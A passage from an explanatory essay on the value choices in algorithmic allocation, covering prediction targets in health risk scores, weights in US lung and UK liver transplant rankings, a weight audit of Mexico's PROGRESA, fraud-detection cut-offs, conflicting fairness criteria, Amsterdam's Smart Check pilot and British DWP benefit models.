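That is the figure people usually quote, but it relies on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be. A working system has to predict illness from the previous year's records. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in the target:

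| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, and the models perform similarly by ordinary standards, but the share of Black patients is nearly twice as high with the last target as with the first. Of the two results, this one better indicates what an agency can gain by changing a target.

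Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the researchers and the manufacturer began working on a version for general use. Wang and colleagues, who identify the product as Optum's ImpactPro, counted it among systems still in use in 2023 and listed its target as healthcare costs. Their evidence for the target is the 2019 study, however, so Optum may have changed it since. The combined target also corrects only one of the two substitutions. It would take a trial to find out whether the sickest patients gain most from extra nursing.

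### The case against predicting individuals

Wang and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than badly chosen targets. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. The definition excludes both a benefits check that applies hand-written rules and a program that copies examiners' past grades.

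They make seven objections to such systems:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student whom a model flags as likely to drop out may simply be moving to another city, and extra tutoring will not help.
2. The target differs from the thing that matters, as cost differed from need.
3. The people in the training data differ from the people the system will judge. One US pre-trial tool went into use in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data.
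4. Lives are hard to predict. The company Epic claimed that its tool for detecting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Outside researchers measured 0.63.
5. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, no technical repair can equalise every kind of error between them.
6. Proper explanations and appeals cost time and money, which eats into the promised savings.
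7. People change their behaviour to suit the measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Wang and colleagues found 47 systems that fitted their definition, chose eight with serious consequences, and reported at least partial evidence for every objection to each of them. They conclude that developers should have to justify such systems, rather than critics having to show harm each time. In their 2023 draft, they call these systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they write instead that the concerns cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms".

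The evidence is uneven. All seven entries for Velogica, a life insurance tool, are partial or circumstantial, and because the eight systems were picked for their importance, readers cannot infer from them how the other 39 perform. Some objections are also easier to resolve than others. An agency can fix a poor target and collect local data, but better engineering cannot identify which student is about to move house for reasons that nobody has recorded.

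Defenders reply that somebody will make these decisions anyway, and that the alternatives should face the same tests. Wang and colleagues set out much of this case themselves. Human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased, and a caseworker need not state an aim. Rules written by committee tend to be crude, agencies seldom test whether they work, and organised groups can lobby to have their own members added. A caseworker who guesses which student will drop out is also predicting a person's future, with less data, and also does not know who would respond to help.

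The health study offers some support for this reply. After doctors had used their discretion, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of the score would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors worked from lists that the cost score had already shaped, so the study did not test their unaided judgement. It does show that adding a human to a badly aimed system may correct very little.

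Algorithms do not always predict better than people. Wang and colleagues cite research in which COMPAS, the reoffending score used in US courts, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A formula with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which could use 137. The simpler formula also has the advantage that a defendant can check it.

Even when a doctor and an algorithm are equally accurate, the vendor's choice of target affects everyone the product scores, while a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. By industry estimates, tools of this class cover about 200 million Americans a year. The same reach makes errors easier to correct, since changing one target is simpler than retraining thousands of doctors. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence before an agency deploys a system than before a caseworker opens a file,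 provided the agency also measures what the caseworkers have been doing. Wang and colleagues allow for such comparisons, accepting that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would cause other serious harm.

### Questions to ask about a target

A reviewer can put the following questions to any agency that proposes a target, and should expect documents in reply.

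1. *Which principle does the target serve?* The agency should name it and give its reasons for rejecting need, benefit, a queue or a lottery, whichever it did not choose.
2. *How many substitutions separate the target from the purpose?* Writing them one per line ("benefit, so need, so cost") usually exposes the weakest.
3. *Who has the same score but a different need?* The comparison requires a measure from outside the system, such as blood tests or home visits, with separate results for each group that might be worse off.
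4. *Whom would another defensible target select?* If two reasonable targets produce very different lists, officials with authority over the policy should choose between them.
5. *Does the action help the people at the top of the list?* A small trial that assigns help at random among eligible people is the most direct evidence.
6. *Who is missing from the records?* People who never used a service leave no trace in its data, and may need it most.
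7. *What does the ranking do at the budget the agency really has?* Officials should see each group's chance of getting anything, both as a gap and as a ratio.
8. *How do the current staff, a short formula and a lottery perform on the same cases?* The measure of success should not be the system's own target, or the system will win by construction.
9. *What result would lead the agency to drop the target?* The agency should write down its answer before the first results arrive.

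## Weighing people and outcomes against each other

Many allocation systems serve several aims. A transplant service may want to help both the patients closest to death and those who will live longest with a new organ, and these are often different people. Designers usually handle the conflict with a weighted score, like the one that ranks patients waiting for lung transplants in the US.

Suppose a service rates two patients from 0 to 1 on urgency and on expected outcome:

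| Patient | Urgency | Outcome | Score with weights of 50 and 50 | Score with weights of 35 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.5 | 65 | 53 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.8 | 60 | 54 |

With equal weights of 50, P comes first. If the service cuts the weight on urgency to 35, Q comes first, although neither patient has changed. The order flips at 37.5, where P's lead of 0.4 on urgency is worth 15 points, the same as Q's lead of 0.3 on outcome. The weights therefore set an exchange rate between urgency and outcome. Doubling both would change nothing, because only their ratio affects the order.

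The effect of a weight also depends on the rating scale. If every patient had an urgency rating between 0.1 and 0.2, a weight of 50 could separate any two of them by at most 5 points. People who debate the weights without looking at the scales may misjudge how much each factor affects the score.

### The US lung score

Until 2023, the US lung transplant system sorted patients into groups before comparing how ill they were. In HRSA's example, one group was patients who had the same blood type as the donor and were within 250 nautical miles. Everyone in an earlier group ranked above everyone in a later one, so a dying patient just outside the distance limit could rank below a healthier one inside it.

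The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules, decided in December 2018 to replace such boundaries with a single score for every organ, according to Alcorn (2019), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*. Lungs were the first organ to change, as OPTN (2021) explains, and their score took effect in March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the weights before and after a change that the board approved in November 2025:

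| Component | What earns points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Short expected survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Outcome | Long expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology | Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.2 |
| Access | Being under 18 at registration, or a past living donor | 25 | 23.6 |
| Efficiency | A short distance between the hospitals | 10 | 15 |

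OPTN set the original weights partly by asking members of the transplant community to compare aims two at a time, such as urgency against survival after the transplant, or biology against access for children. OPTN (2020) reports the answers, including a breakdown by demographic group. The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, turns these comparisons into weights. Someone who says that urgency matters twice as much as children's access and four times as much as biology would get weights in the ratio 4:2:1, or about 57, 29 and 14 out of 100. If the same person also says that access and biology matter equally, the answers conflict, and the method finds the weights that fit them best.

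The Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) describes a public dashboard on which anyone could change the weights and rating scales and see how the order of patients changed.

According to Valapour and colleagues, these comparisons led to weights of 15% for biology and 20% for access, but the committee wanted more analysis of how different weights on urgency, outcome and efficiency would affect patients. Those three components carried 60 of the 100 points in the final score. The committee had a good reason to wait, since people who say in the abstract that urgency matters more than outcome cannot know how many deaths their answer would cause or prevent. But waiting also gave experts reading simulations the most influence over the largest trade-offs.

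The headline weights alone are a poor guide to how patients will rank, as three imaginary patients in HRSA's guide show. The most urgent is a 69-year-old with 200 expected days of life in the next year without a transplant, who scores 40.7. A ten-year-old with 247 days scores 59.3. The least urgent, a sixteen-year-old with 347 days, scores 67.6 and comes first. Urgency has one of the largest weights, yet it separates the most and least urgent of the three by only 3 points, because urgency scores differ little among patients who are not close to death. The sixteen-year-old gets 18.9 points for age and 14.1 for biology. There is a case for this order, because the sixteen-year-old's antibodies and small stature rule out nearly every donor, and this patient may not get another chance if a suitable pair of lungs goes to somebody else.

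#### Blood type

Patients of any blood type can take lungs from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors, but type O patients can take lungs only from these donors. Under the old groups, patients with the same blood type as the donor came first, which protected type O patients from competing with patients of other blood types. The 2023 score dropped that priority and gave points for blood type instead.

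In a public comment on OPTN's update, Neeraj Sinha writes that transplant rates for type O patients then fell because the simulations had underestimated the effect of removing the priority. In September 2023 OPTN raised these patients' points to 5, and their transplant rates improved.

A patient can face such a large disadvantage and receive few points for it because of the rating scale. The score still rates height and antibodies on a curve that rises steeply only when almost no donors are suitable. A patient who cannot use half of all donors gets about 9% of the available points on that curve, or less than half a point out of 5. The current blood-type scale gives type O patients 100% of the points, type B 45%, type A 6% and type AB none. OPTN could therefore have greatly changed the points for each blood type in 2023 while keeping the same weight.

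#### Distance

The November 2025 change was instead a response to HRSA's findings that more lungs were going to patients out of the official order, and that the rise coincided with the new score. OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on efficiency from 10 to 15 and reduce all the other weights in proportion. OPTN expects shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance, though it says the change will not end out-of-order allocation.

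Because the other weights all shrank by the same proportion, their values relative to one another stayed the same, but each now offsets less distance. Suppose two patients differ only in urgency and location. One is 400 nautical miles from the donor and is expected to live 60 days without a transplant. The other is 1,000 nautical miles away. Under the new weights, the distant patient's score equals the nearer patient's only if the distant patient is expected to live about 5 days without a transplant. Under the old weights, with the same distance scale, the scores would have been equal at about 23 days.

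Patients and doctors who commented on the change objected to its content and to how OPTN made it. They wrote that the lung committee had unanimously opposed it, that early modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients, and that out-of-order allocation was already falling. Sinha pointed out that the change also cut the points for type O patients to 4.72, two years after OPTN had raised them, and that nobody had published an analysis of the combined effect of the three changes to blood-type priority.

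The objectors were defending a score that seemed to be working. The trade magazine RT reports that patients on the waiting list became less likely to die or drop off it under the 2023 score, and that the most urgent 5% were three times less likely to die waiting than under the system used before 2017. These before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the score's effect from the effects of other changes in transplant medicine, but they give the objectors a reason to ask for evidence before anyone changes the weights.

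OPTN plans to score every organ in this way but has not yet done so for all of them. HRSA's *Current policy & guidance* describes a system of circles for livers, in which the first offers generally go to the most urgent patients at hospitals within a certain distance of the donor.

### The five-year limit in the UK liver scheme

In 2018, the UK made expected benefit the main basis for allocating donated livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the scheme's aims as gaining more years of life from donated livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list. The scheme ranks most adults by a Transplant Benefit Score, which is the number of days a patient is predicted to live over the next five years (1,826 days) with the donated liver, minus the number predicted without it.

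The patient's age is one of the variables in the calculation. The five-year limit also affects patients of different ages differently, because it gives every day after the fifth year a weight of zero. Suppose a 62-year-old would live one year without a transplant and ten years with one, while a 30-year-old would live three years without and thirty with:

| Patient | Gain over a lifetime | Gain within five years |
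|---|---|---|
| Aged 62 | 10 − 1 = 9 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years |
| Aged 30 | 30 − 3 = 27 years | 5 − 3 = 2 years |

The younger patient gains three times as much over a lifetime but half as much within the limit, and so ranks lower.

Modelling based on patients assessed in Edinburgh shows a similar pattern. The figures are medians, so the columns do not subtract exactly:

| Age group | Days alive without a transplant | Days alive with a transplant | Benefit score |
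|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 49 | 861 | 1,573 | 706 |
| 60 and over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,317 |

The two groups had equally severe liver disease by the usual measures. The score was intended to measure benefit, but it has come to measure mostly urgency. With a transplant, both groups come close to the score's maximum of 1,826 days, so nearly all the difference in their scores comes from how soon they would die without one.

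PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, argues that the limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. It quotes the modellers' conclusion that some older patients who are too well to qualify for the waiting list have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with very urgent disease.

A score that relies on survival over a few years can also disadvantage patients with liver cancer. Someone with a small tumour and an otherwise working liver may live for some time without a transplant, so the predicted gain from one is modest. But the tumour may grow until a transplant is no longer possible. According to the joint statement, the scheme's monitors found an unintended consequence for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, and adjusted the algorithm. The organisations do not say whether the time limit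 caused it. In April 2025 they were still asking whether the adjustment had worked.

#### The case for the scheme

In the scheme's defence, its designers lacked longer-term data when they set it up, as the patient organisations accept. A thirty-year prediction would also have relied on data from transplant patients treated with much older medicine. And if older patients do die sooner without a transplant, treating them first may save more people overall, because younger patients are more likely to survive until another liver becomes available.

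The patient organisations also accept that fewer people have died while waiting. The official long-run figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Their share was 10% to 11% in the three years before the scheme, and between 6% and 12% in the years since. Some of those years included the pandemic, when the service suspended the ordinary rules for several months. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

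The argument that younger patients can wait does not account for how ill they can be while waiting. One patient quoted by PSC Support waited more than three years for a liver and was too ill to work by the second year. The benefit score gives each day of that wait the same weight as a day in good health.

The scheme does allow for some suffering that survival figures miss, but outside the score. A random draw sends about one in ten of the livers that reach the non-emergency stage to patients with "variant syndromes", a category that can include people listed because of unbearable itching. Patients with variant syndromes made up a similar share of new adult registrations, 9% in 2017/18 and 10% in 2024/25. If designers cannot agree how many days of life it is worth to relieve itching, they can reserve a fixed share of livers for these patients instead, though the size of that share is still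 a value judgement.

#### Changes since 2018

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the statistical estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion by the monitoring committee, it set the factor for whether the patient was in hospital to zero in the non-cancer models. That factor was statistically significant, so the organisation was overriding the fitted model on other grounds.

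A formal review went further, recommending that the score stop using age as an unadjusted variable, be based on need, including quality of life, and give extra points to patients with certain diagnoses. Patients would also be able to appeal and to calculate their scores. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a September 2025 draft, endorses these recommendations. The charity has a direct interest in the result because it speaks for people with a liver disease that often begins in their twenties or thirties. It complains that NHS Blood and Transplant had left some agreed changes undone for more than five years.

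In November 2025, statisticians were still examining what effects the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The following month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written some of the published criticism of the score, and Mumford runs the organisation's transplant statistics.

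### From a ranking back to its weights

The liver example also works in reverse. Suppose someone defends the scheme's order as the best way to maximise years of life, with some people's years perhaps counting for more than others'. If w is the weight on a person's gain and b is the size of the gain, ranking person 1 above person 2 implies:

w₁ × b₁ > w₂ × b₂, and therefore w₁ / w₂ > b₂ / b₁

The 62-year-old gains 9 years and the 30-year-old gains 27. Putting the older patient first therefore implies that a year for the older patient counts for more than three times as much as a year for the younger one, which probably nobody involved in the scheme believes.

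Putting the younger patient first would show much less. It would imply only that each of the younger patient's years counts for more than a third as much as each of the older patient's, which is consistent with favouring either patient or neither. A high rank is therefore evidence of favouritism only if the people who hold it gain no more than those ranked below them.

A single comparison sets only a limit on the ratio of two weights, but thousands of comparisons can narrow it down. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turn this into a method for auditing policies and test it on PROGRESA, the Mexican cash programme. They first estimate how much each household would gain. They then find the weights that make the actual ranking most likely, allowing for some random error. In their model, the value of paying a household is:

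household's weight × (a fixed value for receiving the money + the value of each measured effect)

The estimates of benefit come from the programme's staggered start. Officials chose 320 of the 506 study villages at random to join in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption per person, sick days among young children, and missed school days among older ones. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16% and reduced sick days slightly, but had almost no effect on school attendance.

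The audit covers 7,767 households with children in both age groups. In the results below, a positive number means the characteristic moves a household up or adds to its weight, and a negative number means the opposite. The numbers are on a logarithmic scale, so small values are close to percentages.

| Characteristic | Effect on place in 1999 ranking | Weight implied by 1999 ranking | Weight implied by 2003 formula | Weight stated by residents in 2023 |
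|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Higher income | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Each extra member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

Indigenous households ranked higher than others, but they also gained much more from the programme. Given those larger gains, the ranking is consistent with valuing their welfare about a sixth less than that of other households. If the programme had weighted all households equally, it would have ranked indigenous households higher still, at 1.99 instead of 0.61. By contrast, poorer and less educated households kept most of their advantage in the ranking after the researchers accounted for how much households gained, so the ranking did favour them.

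The audit also estimates that about 55% of the programme's implied value came from handing over the money itself and 45% from higher consumption. Health and schooling together accounted for less than 1%, although official documents had stressed both. These last two estimates are imprecise, so they are weak evidence that officials did not care about health or schooling.

For the last column, Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 residents of Mexico in 2023 about how they would divide help between households. Residents slightly favoured indigenous households and put more value on children's health than the 1999 ranking implied. On indigenous status and income, their answers were closer to the formula that the government introduced in 2003. Because the survey took place more than twenty years after the original decisions, it cannot show whether the first ranking went against public opinion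 at the time.

Changing the weights can reorder households without changing average outcomes much. A ranking based on the residents' values would have moved indigenous households up sharply, to 2.29, but raised average consumption by only about 1.4%. An official who looked only at average results might miss how much the choice of weights matters to the families who gain or lose a place.

### What an audit of this kind needs

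The first requirement is a reliable estimate of how much each kind of person gains. PROGRESA had a large randomised trial, which most allocation systems lack. Even there, the researchers had to extend their estimates to the 14% of households that were not eligible for payments. They also could not tell whether some households shared more of the money with their neighbours than others did. If some did, the ranking undervalued the benefit to the village of paying them. In VoxDev, the authors suggest that local groups could audit a proposed vaccine plan and take the results to a public hearing. The groups would not need the government's permission, but they would need estimates from a trial.

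The auditor also has to choose which outcomes count, because the method treats any omitted effect as absent or worthless. When Björkegren and colleagues left out consumption, the implied weights returned to roughly the pattern of the raw ranking, which appears to strongly favour indigenous households. When they measured consumption in pesos instead of percentages, the implied weight on indigenous households became positive, though still small beside the other weights. It was also positive when they used only the list of who was eligible instead of the full ranking. The finding that benefit explains most of the apparent favouritism is therefore much more robust than the finding that the programme disfavoured indigenous households. Choosing between pesos and percentages is itself a judgement about how much an extra peso matters to a poor family, so the audit depends on the kind of value judgement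 it is meant to measure.

The method also needs some characteristics that affect how much a household gains but that officials did not want to reward, so that it can separate the value of people from the value of outcomes. The researchers used fine details of household composition, such as the number of men aged 55 or over. If officials did care about one of these details, auditors could mistake that concern for an interest in consumption or health. Auditors who cannot defend the assumption that officials did not care about these details can set some of the weights themselves and estimate the rest, as the researchers also did.

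The deepest assumption is that the ranking maximises something. PROGRESA's designers classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then built a score from other characteristics to approximate that classification. Community meetings reviewed the resulting list and changed a few cases. The designers did not rank households by predicted benefit, and they could not have known the trial's results in advance. The implied weights therefore describe what somebody would have to value to defend the ranking as the best available. They can show that a policy conflicts with its stated aims, but they are poor evidence of anyone's motives. The method would produce weights even for a queue run strictly by date of joining, and those weights would appear to favour whichever kind of person tends to join early.

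## Setting the cut-off and dividing the errors

A model that predicts fraud gives each claim a probability, and the agency has to decide how high that probability must be before it acts. With a lower cut-off, the agency catches more fraud but also investigates more honest people. Where it should set the cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### From the cost of errors to a cut-off

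Let q be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Let cFP be the cost of a false positive, here the investigation of an honest person, and cFN the cost of a false negative, here a missed fraud. If the agency investigates, it makes a mistake only when the claim is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × cFP. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is q × cFN. Investigating is better when:

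q × cFN > (1 − q) × cFP, and therefore q > cFP / (cFP + cFN)

If a missed fraud is four times as bad as a wrongful investigation, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and if the reverse is true, it is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Two officials who hold these views could agree on every fact about a claim with a 0.5 probability of fraud and still disagree about whether to investigate it, and their disagreement is an example of inductive risk.

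The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If every check also costs k in staff time, whether or not it finds fraud, the cut-off becomes (cFP + k)/(cFP + cFN). If cFP is 1, cFN is 4 and k is 0.5, the cut-off rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

Often nobody discusses how bad each error is, and the number of staff determines the cut-off. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims and can check 500. It ranks them by probability of fraud and checks the top 500, the last of which has a probability of 0.35. Rearranging the formula shows that a cut-off of t treats a missed fraud as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a wrongful investigation, or about 1.9 times here. If budget cuts then leave staff for only 200 checks and the cut-off rises to 0.6, the ratio falls to 0.67. The agency now acts as if a wrongful investigation were worse than a missed fraud, although nobody there has changed their view of the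 two errors.

An agency should work out one cut-off from the costs and another from staff capacity, then use the higher one. If the costs give 0.2 but staff can only check claims at 0.35 or above, some claims that deserve a check will not get one, which is a reason to hire more staff. If staff could check claims down to 0.1, the agency should still stop at 0.2, because going lower would mean investigating people only because investigators are available. This matters when governments expand their fraud teams. In an October 2026 answer in the UK Parliament's records, the British minister mentioned up to 3,000 additional counter-fraud staff.

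The formula also requires the scores to be true probabilities, so about 20 in every 100 claims scored 0.2 should turn out to be fraudulent. Statisticians call such a model calibrated.

### Five ways to compare groups

The cut-off settles how many errors the system makes, but not who bears them. To compare groups such as men and women, or citizens and foreigners, people mostly use one of these criteria:

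- *Statistical parity:* the system flags the same share of each group.
- *Equal precision:* of the people it flags, the same share in each group are really fraudulent.
- *Equal false positive rates:* of the honest people, it flags the same share in each group.
- *Equal false negative rates:* of the fraudulent people, it misses the same share in each group.
- *Equal false positive share:* the people it wrongly flags make up the same share of each whole group, honest and fraudulent members together.

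Each sounds like a plain requirement of equal treatment, but a system usually cannot meet all of them.

### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict comes from differences in the base rate, which is the share of a group whose claims really are fraudulent. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with 200 fraudulent claims in the first and 100 in the second. In both groups, the model misses half the fraud, and half the people it flags have made fraudulent claims.

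In the first group, the model catches 100 fraudulent claims and flags 100 of the 800 honest people, or 12.5%. In the second, it catches 50 and flags 50 of the 900 honest people, or 5.6%. In both groups, half of the flags are correct and the model misses the same share of fraud, yet an honest person in the first group is more than twice as likely to face an investigation.

The general relationship is:

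FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of honest people whom the model flags.
- p is the base rate.
- PPV, or positive predictive value, is precision, the share of flagged people who are fraudulent.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of fraudulent people whom the model misses.

This follows from counting the people the model flags. In a group of N people, it correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) people. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number it wrongly flags, and dividing the result by the number of honest people, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate (FPR). If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ.

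The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity in 2017 in a study of COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions. The score must be calibrated in each group, its average must be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and its average must also be the same among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

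A designer can choose which measure will differ. Suppose results for the second group stay as they are:

| Equal in both groups | What differs | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and false negative rate | False positive rate | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| Precision and false positive rate | False negative rate | 78% | 50% |
| False positive and false negative rates | Precision | 69% | 50% |

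The conflict disappears when base rates are equal, and it is small when they are close. With base rates of 0.11 and 0.10, the false positive rates in the example would be 6.2% and 5.6%. The conflict also disappears if the model never flags an honest person, because precision is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every group. Such a model can still miss fraud, as long as it misses the same share of fraud in each group.

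In practice, p is the recorded base rate. If past investigators were harsher on one group, the records will overstate that group's base rate, and some of the apparent conflict will come from the investigators' mistakes.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair system. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the person's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites figures from a city official showing that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first check from caseworkers. It wanted to run fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them,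 and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

#### Safeguards

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of algorithm whose predictions people can trace. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

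Comments from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, led the city to drop age and reduce the number of variables. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city chose equal false positive share from the possible criteria. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the same investigation, explains that officials wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. They rejected equal precision as too focused on the model's efficiency.

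#### The bias and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports also compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

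| Measure for the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks worse for non-Dutch applicants on three measures and worse for Dutch applicants on the other. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. Because of that difference, the identity gives a false positive rate of 43% for non-Dutch applicants even if their precision and false negative rate had matched those for Dutch applicants. If the city had met its own criterion, with 13.7% of each group wrongly flagged, the false positive rates would have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants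 and 26% for Dutch ones. The base rates are doubtful, because the city admitted that its labels depended on subjective interpretation.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do before deploying a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the remaining cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and characteristics common among non-Western applicants. The gap in false positive share almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

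Other gaps widened, including the difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that disparity also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

The identity rules out equality on every measure at once, but a poor model can improve on several of them together, for instance if better data reduce its errors in both groups. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the result when it concludes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

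#### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged.

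The cut-off probably explains the extra investigations. The city set it at 0.56, which would treat a wrongful investigation as slightly worse than a missed error if scores matched real probabilities. But more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. If the true share among applicants was 7%, and the training cases were otherwise typical, a score of 0.56 corresponded to about a 9% chance that an application warranted investigation. On those assumptions, the city was treating a missed error as ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation. It could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

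The reversed bias is harder to explain, and the pilot was small enough that chance could have contributed. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men, a relative gap of 22% or more in either direction would appear about one time in eight even when men and women faced the same risk of being wrongly flagged.

The project team wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

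The city sent applications back to the caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told Pulitzer Center's reporters that stopping was "a bit like no decision". His criticism is partly fair, but the pilot had produced no evidence that the model was better than the caseworkers, and it had increased the number of people under investigation.

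### The British model for choosing claims to review

DWP, the British benefits department, is testing a model for Universal Credit reviews. Its purpose is similar to Smart Check's, but it covers people who already receive the benefit. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes these reviews as checks that claimants are getting the correct amount. An incorrect claim may involve fraud, or the department may be paying someone too little. The consequences of a false negative therefore depend on whether the model is also meant to find underpaid claimants.

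In its November 2026 report on the test, International Business Times UK cites researchers' warnings that the model could disadvantage some claimants. A month earlier, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic (traits such as age, sex and race that equality law covers). The minister denied that any model directly refers claims for investigation, and gave no rates.

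#### Fairness findings for the advances model

DWP has published more about its older model, which checks requests for Universal Credit advances. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* covers an internal assessment that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained under freedom of information law. The assessment showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said it had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

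DWP's fairness assessment of July 2025 gives figures for the year to March 2025. The first column below shows how likely the model was to refer a group's requests to staff, relative to a comparison group. The second shows how likely staff were to refuse a request the model had referred.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
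| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

For claimants aged 66 and over, the referral ratio was 49.24, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

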